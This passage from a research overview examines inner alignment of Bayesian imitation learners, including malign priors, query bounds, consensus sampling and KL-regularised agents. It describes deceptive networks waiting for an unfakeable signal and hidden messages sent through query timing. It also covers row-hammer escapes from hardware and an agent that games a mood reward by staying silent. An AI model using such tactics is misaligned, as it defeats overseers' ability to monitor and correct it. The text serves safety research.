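Christiano replied that a part of a computation can take longer to write down than the whole. A short program can generate a much longer program that simulates a person and then run it. In the malign prior argument, the short program is the physics of the agents' universe. One might try to take whatever reasoning the agents use to compress the person and build it directly into an honest model. Christiano thought this step was the central problem. If it worked, people could use the simplest model and would need no further solution to inner alignment. Cohen said that this was his main view, and that he worked on inner alignment in case it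 was wrong.

Cohen also asked whether Christiano's argument proves too much. If a malign model outweighs the true model on data from our world, a second malign model should outweigh the first on data generated by the first, and so on. Christiano answered that the first malign model wins by replacing a bad prior with a better one, and that there is no reason to expect the same gain a second time.

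Cohen and Hutter returned to the question in a 2025 *AI Magazine* reply to Christiano's "Cartesian Demon Argument". The agents in Christiano's story can't see which data a predictor has observed, so they must broadcast samples from a range of "important and exploitable" worlds and hope for a match. Cohen and Hutter contend that a hypothesis that samples from the same range directly, without any agents, is much simpler. Both hypotheses must still specify which world the data come from and where in it they originate, so adding agents doesn't simplify that part. The agents would also have to persist despite the futility of the effort and the resources required. If the version with agents were simpler, they argue, we should believe it about our own lives.

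They do not estimate the length of either hypothesis, and the comparison is open to Christiano's earlier rebuttal. The direct hypothesis must spell out what makes a world important and exploitable, whereas the agents can work this out themselves, which takes computing time but doesn't make the program longer. As for our own lives, Christiano told Kosoy in 2021 that such arguments require a very close match between the prior people write down and the one they actually hold.

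The few numbers available are guesses. Xu estimated that malign hypotheses gain 30 to 40 bits by specializing in important decisions. If that were their whole net advantage, they could force roughly a billion to a trillion queries under Kosoy's formula. That is far below 2^100 but still a lot for a demonstrator to answer.

### Queries at the worst moment

Even a few queries could do harm if malign hypotheses control when they happen, an objection Demski called the "deal-breaker" in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. A system might query when it expects a poor answer, or when querying is dangerous, as when a self-driving car hands over control during an evasive maneuver. Demski argued that keeping the system away from urgent tasks would not be enough, because every query affects the world a little, and a malign hypothesis only has to force one when that small effect would grow into a catastrophe.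 Theorems 4 and 5 offer no protection against such effects, because their fairness condition assumes they don't occur.

Nor can the operators keep the system in a safe setting until it has finished learning, because they may have no usable estimate of when the last query will come. If the hypotheses are deterministic programs of at most l bits, every query removes at least one, so there are fewer than 2^(l+1) queries in total. But a short program can count to an enormous number before it deviates. The longest time that a program of a given length can run before halting is called a busy beaver number, and these numbers grow faster than any computable function. Demski concluded that the best available limit on the time to convergence is of this kind.

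Cohen thought keeping a demonstrator always available would be a minor burden, since one person could serve many systems. He also thought a malign hypothesis gains little in imitation learning by forcing a query at a bad moment. If the demonstrator would act badly when called at that moment, accurate models predict the bad action, and the imitator takes it with or without a query. For cars, he suggested warning the demonstrator a few steps ahead. The demonstrator would start driving in a simulator, and the car would follow their actions only once they had got their bearings.

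Demski still saw the request for feedback as an output channel that a sufficiently intelligent malign hypothesis could exploit. Cohen answered that the channel is very narrow. A malign model can force one query and then loses its weight, and choosing one step out of a million conveys only about 20 bits. He doubted that even a billion well-timed requests could cause human extinction. Models acting together could send more, since a pattern of 1,000 queries among a million steps can encode about 11,400 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes. But Cohen noted that any model outside the plan could garble the message with a query of its own. The danger from timing thus depends partly on how many malign models there are and whether they can coordinate, two unsettled questions that also affect the number of queries. Demski continued to regard the channel as his main worry.

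Kosoy pointed out that a malign hypothesis might also act without forcing a query, through the physical side effects of the computation that runs it. Requiring hypotheses to agree on outputs does not prevent this. The best remedy she knew was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, but she warned that the extra computation might be prohibitive.

Christiano objected that if many systems use the same method, malign hypotheses might make them all stop and wait for instructions at the same moment. Kosoy's algorithm assumed that queries are harmless, though she said people should question this. She proposed not relying on the method for trillions of robots and starting instead with a single AI project that researches how to organize the world. She likewise told Demski that the system was a first stage, which people would use to design its successor and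 would not put in self-driving cars. A research project can usually wait for an answer, but restricting the system this way excludes the time-critical uses that prompted the objection.

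## Whether the assumptions hold for real learning systems

The theorems assume that one model on the imitator's list matches the demonstrator exactly, and that the imitator can compare all the models on the list. Developers of neural networks normally train one large network at a time and don't expect it to match a person exactly.

### An exact model of a person

Cohen's remark that an imitator can be bigger than the person it imitates did not convince Demski, who argued in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that an exact model of a person is still out of reach. Even if a person's behavior were deterministic, the learner's list of hypotheses would have to include an exact copy of that person's brain. Demski put the number required at 10^100, a deliberately low figure that allows for only 100 neurons with ten meaningfully different states each. Running them all would take 10^100 times the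 processing power of a brain. If 10^100 models start with equal weight and α is a hundredth of w(π^d), the bound on queries in Theorem 1 is also very large, about 5 × 10^407 for two actions.

Cohen replied that he had meant "realistic in theory", and that he did not expect anyone to compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain. Demski had doubts about the theory as well, because a computer that sends queries to the demonstrator also influences them, so an exact model of the demonstrator might have to include the computer. The fairness condition rules this out by assumption. Cohen thought the computer would in practice be a minor influence on the demonstrator's behavior.

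A model that is good but not exact can lose weight by chance. Demski imagined an imitator learning from a woman called Sally, who has strong opinions about flowers, butter and many other things, none of which can be deduced from the others. In his example, a benign model happens to be right about flowers and a malign one about butter. If Sally is then mainly concerned with butter for a while, the benign model may lose so much weight that it leaves the top set, and the remaining malign models can agree on a treacherous turn. Cohen pointed out that Theorem 2 bounds the probability of ever losing the true model, so the risk does not build up over time. But the theorem applies only to an exact model, and Demski noted that without one the ranking of the models can keep changing forever.

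For example, a demonstrator might choose between a and b by tossing a fair coin. The imitator starts with two equally weighted models, one assigning probability 0.6 to a and the other 0.4, so both are equally wrong. Each time the demonstrator chooses a, the ratio of the first model's weight to the second's is multiplied by 1.5, and each b divides it by 1.5. With α = 0.001, one model drops out of the top set once either action has been chosen 18 more times than the other, which takes 324 queries on average. After that the imitator has only one model to consult, so it never queries again and never corrects its error.

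Cohen's answer was to consider the model that is best at the end of a finite lifetime. That model can't have fallen too far behind at any point, so a small enough α would have kept it in the top set. In the example, there is a probability of about 99% that the model leading after 10,000 queries never trailed by 130 choices or more. Keeping it in the top set would take an α of roughly 10^−23. Cohen also argued that ignorance should affect malign and benign models equally, since for every malign model that knows about butter there should be a benign one that knows the same. He conceded that this works only for an exhaustive search, and that a practical method of generating hypotheses might miss the benign model.

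Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that realizability is infeasible in many contexts because a computational model will always differ somewhat from the real demonstrator. They think it plausible that if the best available approximation rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they leave the proof to others.

### Bayesian updating and gradient descent

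Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which starts with one network and repeatedly adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce its error. It doesn't maintain a set of competing models or compute posterior weights for them. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger at first objected that Cohen had "assumed the entire inner alignment problem away". He took the Bayesian imitator to be the trained model, and nobody can guarantee that training will produce a perfect Bayesian.

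Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that Bayesian updating represents the training process, which could select a malign model. He thought the algorithm was "clearly doing something solution-like" because it prevents this with some probability, but he agreed with Hubinger that it mostly did not address what makes the problem hard in practice. Kosoy called Hubinger's criticism "completely unfair". She thought the problem exists even for perfect Bayesians, and that the lack of a good mathematical theory of deep learning is a broader and largely separate problem. Hubinger withdrew the comment, saying he had misread the setup, and later wrote that he was much more excited about the research now that he understood it.

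They still disagreed about what "inner alignment" should cover. Hubinger, who had coined the term, thought most of the existential risk came from the lack of worst-case guarantees for methods like deep learning, and he wanted the term to refer to that. John Wentworth, another commenter, warned that using one term for problems with different causes makes the causes harder to see. Hubinger denied that he was redefining it. In the comments on Demski's prospectus, Wentworth proposed reserving the term for malign agents that exploit an imperfect search. By this definition, the 2021 result concerns only outer alignment, because it is about exact Bayesian inference. Demski replied that malign priors need a solution whatever people call them.

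Hubinger still had a narrower objection, that gradient descent finds whichever well-performing network is easiest to reach. He compared this to selecting the single most probable (MAP) model. He saw no obvious way to make gradient descent return the top several models, and without them the learner has no true model to block a bad action. If the easiest network to find is deceptive, he wrote, the existence of an honest one is "cold comfort". He thought more computing power would not help, because he expected developers to get better results from a local search with almost any amount of it.

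Cohen doubted that a strictly local search could lead to general intelligence. Scientists come up with many hypotheses and design experiments to tell them apart, so a learner that does science must consider different models somewhere. Hubinger answered that gradient descent only has to find a network that can do science, much as evolution produced people without being intelligent itself. Cohen allowed that a large network might compare very different models of the world internally. That would not restore the safety argument, because internal disagreement doesn't trigger a query unless someone can detect it. Demski asked how anyone would check for consensus inside such a network, and so far there is no good answer.

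### Getting several models from neural networks

Kosoy expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference in some sense, and she suggested several substitutes for the top set. Developers could train many networks from different random starting points, or add noise to the training, and see where the results differ. They could measure confidence with a neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical description of extremely wide networks that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. They could also train a second network to make the opposite prediction and compare how hard the two were to train.

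In her most detailed proposal, a network practices in a large number of artificial environments and learns when to ask. The trainers know the true probability q of each outcome, and the network either asks for help, which earns 0, or gives its own probabilities p. With one choice of the two adjustable constants, its reward for predicting is

1 − 0.9 × (the largest value of (p + 0.01)/(q + 0.01) over all outcomes)

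An exact prediction earns 0.1, while giving a probability of 0.5 to something that never happens earns about −45. Predicting is therefore worthwhile only if the network doesn't greatly overestimate the probability of any outcome. The 2021 imitator avoids such overestimates by using the lowest probability assigned by any model in its top set.

Hubinger objected that training a network on this reward doesn't guarantee the network will pursue it. A deceptive network could behave well until it saw something the trainers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a huge number that nobody had yet factored. Kosoy replied that in her proposal the real environment is drawn from the same distribution as the artificial ones, so the network can't tell practice from use. Practicing in n environments would then reduce the probability of failure to about 1/n. Hubinger thought a competitive system would need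 access to data like internet text, which would reveal the year and much else about its situation. Kosoy said this was an objection to realizability. Hubinger agreed, given her definition of the term, but seriously questioned whether the assumption could hold in practice.

Training many networks and comparing them is simpler, but they may all make the same mistakes. This was Vlad Mikulik's main worry about the method. The top models might coordinate, or the shortcut used to approximate the posterior might give them correlated errors, and either way they would agree on a bad action. Hubinger cited evidence that networks from the same training process behave very much alike, probably more so as they get larger. Cohen accepted Mikulik's point and said he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

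Demski estimated how much slower such an ensemble would be. If a training method yields a safe system 10% of the time, about ten networks should be enough, for a tenfold slowdown. At 0.01%, the slowdown is about 10,000-fold. These figures are somewhat optimistic even if the runs are independent. At a 10% success rate, ten networks would include a safe one only 65% of the time, and reaching 99% would take 44 networks. Demski thought the runs would be far from independent, since most of the uncertainty is about whether the training method works at all. The safe network also has to predict as well as the malign ones, or it will drop out of the ensemble.

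Cohen disputed the slowdown, arguing that finding the best model by Bayesian methods already involves scoring the others, so keeping the runners-up takes little extra computation. Demski agreed about the idealized method, but said that gradient descent keeps only one network at a time, and that earlier versions from the same run are too similar to the final one to act as a check on it. Christiano expected efficient predictors in general to run a single hypothesis most of the time. Running all the relevant ones could then multiply the computation for every prediction by ε/δ, the same ratio that governs the number of queries in Kosoy's algorithm. Kosoy thought efficient algorithms could probably consider several hypotheses at once, since a malign hypothesis is itself an efficient algorithm that considers both its own world and the one it is attacking.

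Cohen told Demski that, for anyone convinced advanced AI will be made of neural networks, he had reduced inner alignment to extracting diverse models from a network, perhaps with some changes to training. He hoped dozens of neural network experts would work on this, and said that ten hours without success would be no reason to stop. Demski replied that people he knew had spent far longer on the consensus algorithm before deciding it led nowhere.

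Cohen and colleagues describe a simple version of such a learner, built in 2019 by Kunal Menda and colleagues. It defers to the demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagrees enough, which made it more robust. All the earlier experiments that Cohen and colleagues review took place in environments that restart, so they provide little evidence about irreversible mistakes.

### Consensus among models that are safe but inexact

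A later method does not need an exact model. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) start with k models that are already trained and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it and finds the probability each model gives that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k. Otherwise it tries again, and after R failed attempts it abstains.

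Suppose two of three models are safe and the third produces an answer that contains a hidden message. The third model gives this answer a probability of 0.9 and the safe ones give it 0.0001, so the algorithm accepts it about once in 3,000 times. The algorithm accepts an ordinary answer, with probabilities of 0.008, 0.009 and 0.010 from the three models, 94% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", and the operators don't have to write one down. How often the algorithm abstains depends on overlap, the total probability that the safe models assign in common. If the two safe models in the example overlap by 0.2, it abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. Setting R to 44 brings this below 1%, but the bound on risk is then 44 times the safe models' average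 risk.

With s = 1 and R = 1, consensus sampling gives each answer with the lowest probability that any model assigns to it and otherwise abstains. This is the 2021 imitator's rule for a fixed top set, with abstention in place of a query. Unlike the imitator, which learns from the demonstrator's answer, consensus sampling learns nothing when it abstains. However, a malign minority can't force it to abstain as long as the safe majority overlaps enough, while a single dissenting model in the top set can make the imitator query. Kalai and colleagues trace their method to a 2023 copyright protection algorithm by Nikhil Vyas and colleagues, and they do not mention the 2021 paper in their discussion of related work.

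They tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% to zero as R rose from 1 to 4. The test was easy, because the unsafe source gave its own image a probability of one and the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

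Separately trained language models may hardly overlap on long texts, and the algorithm would then nearly always abstain. Training them in similar ways should increase the overlap, but it also makes shared failures more likely. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in a few models than against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training), because some jailbreaks work on many models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method with an algorithm that tracks acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and identifies models that are unsafe for particular tasks.

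### Reward-seeking agents tied to an imitation

Developers already use imitation to restrain language models. They first train a base model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward while penalizing KL divergence from the original base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a 2025 conference paper by Cohen and colleagues, warns about this penalty when the base model is a Bayesian imitator.

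Their proof takes any model of the demonstrator and constructs a variant that behaves identically until some simple event first happens, then pursues nearly the maximum reward. If the variant's program is 30 bits longer, it has at least 2^−30 of the original's prior weight, and data from before the event cannot change that ratio. Since every model has such a variant, the mixture gives the switch a probability of at least about one in a billion. An agent can therefore make the switch for a total penalty of at most 30 bits, no matter how long it continues afterwards or how unlikely the demonstrator would be to do the same. More training data hardly helps, because some simple event will always be new.

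These variants have the same structure as treacherous models, but they don't need to be more probable than the true model, because even a small probability is enough to affect the agent.

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral, a language model from 2023. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the student sounded. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program that scored the student's mood counted an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. Another language model compared transcripts and rated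 the original Mixtral's teaching above this agent's about 89% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who stays silent when a student says, for instance, "I didn't want to bother you". The result suggests that a network trained by gradient descent, like a Bayesian imitator, can fail to rule out simple behavior that people would never show. The experiment didn't test whether policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are generally simple, so it doesn't confirm the whole theory.

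They propose to fix this by using the 2021 imitator as the base model, which relies directly on Theorem 2 of the 2021 paper. As long as the true model is in the top set, an agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. They summarize the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The agent may still aim to outperform the demonstrator, which the 2021 imitator never does, but it must sometimes stop and ask for help.

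The 2021 imitation learner again assumes realizability. Nobody has tested it, because approximating it with a practical amount of computation is still an open problem. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of networks might be a step in the right direction, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

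### Attacks through the hardware

None of these methods stops malign hypotheses from attacking through the physical side effects of computation. Kosoy, who warned of such attacks, calls these hypotheses non-Cartesian daemons. Demski's examples include a model that exploits security holes to reach the outside world or uses a row-hammer attack, which accesses some memory cells so rapidly that neighboring ones change their contents.

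The theorems treat a model only as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so they cannot cover what happens while a computer calculates those probabilities. Cohen agreed that this gap in the 2021 method was worth noting. A smaller α doesn't help, because the imitator has to run a model to find out how well it predicts, and even a model that never enters the top set could affect the hardware while running.
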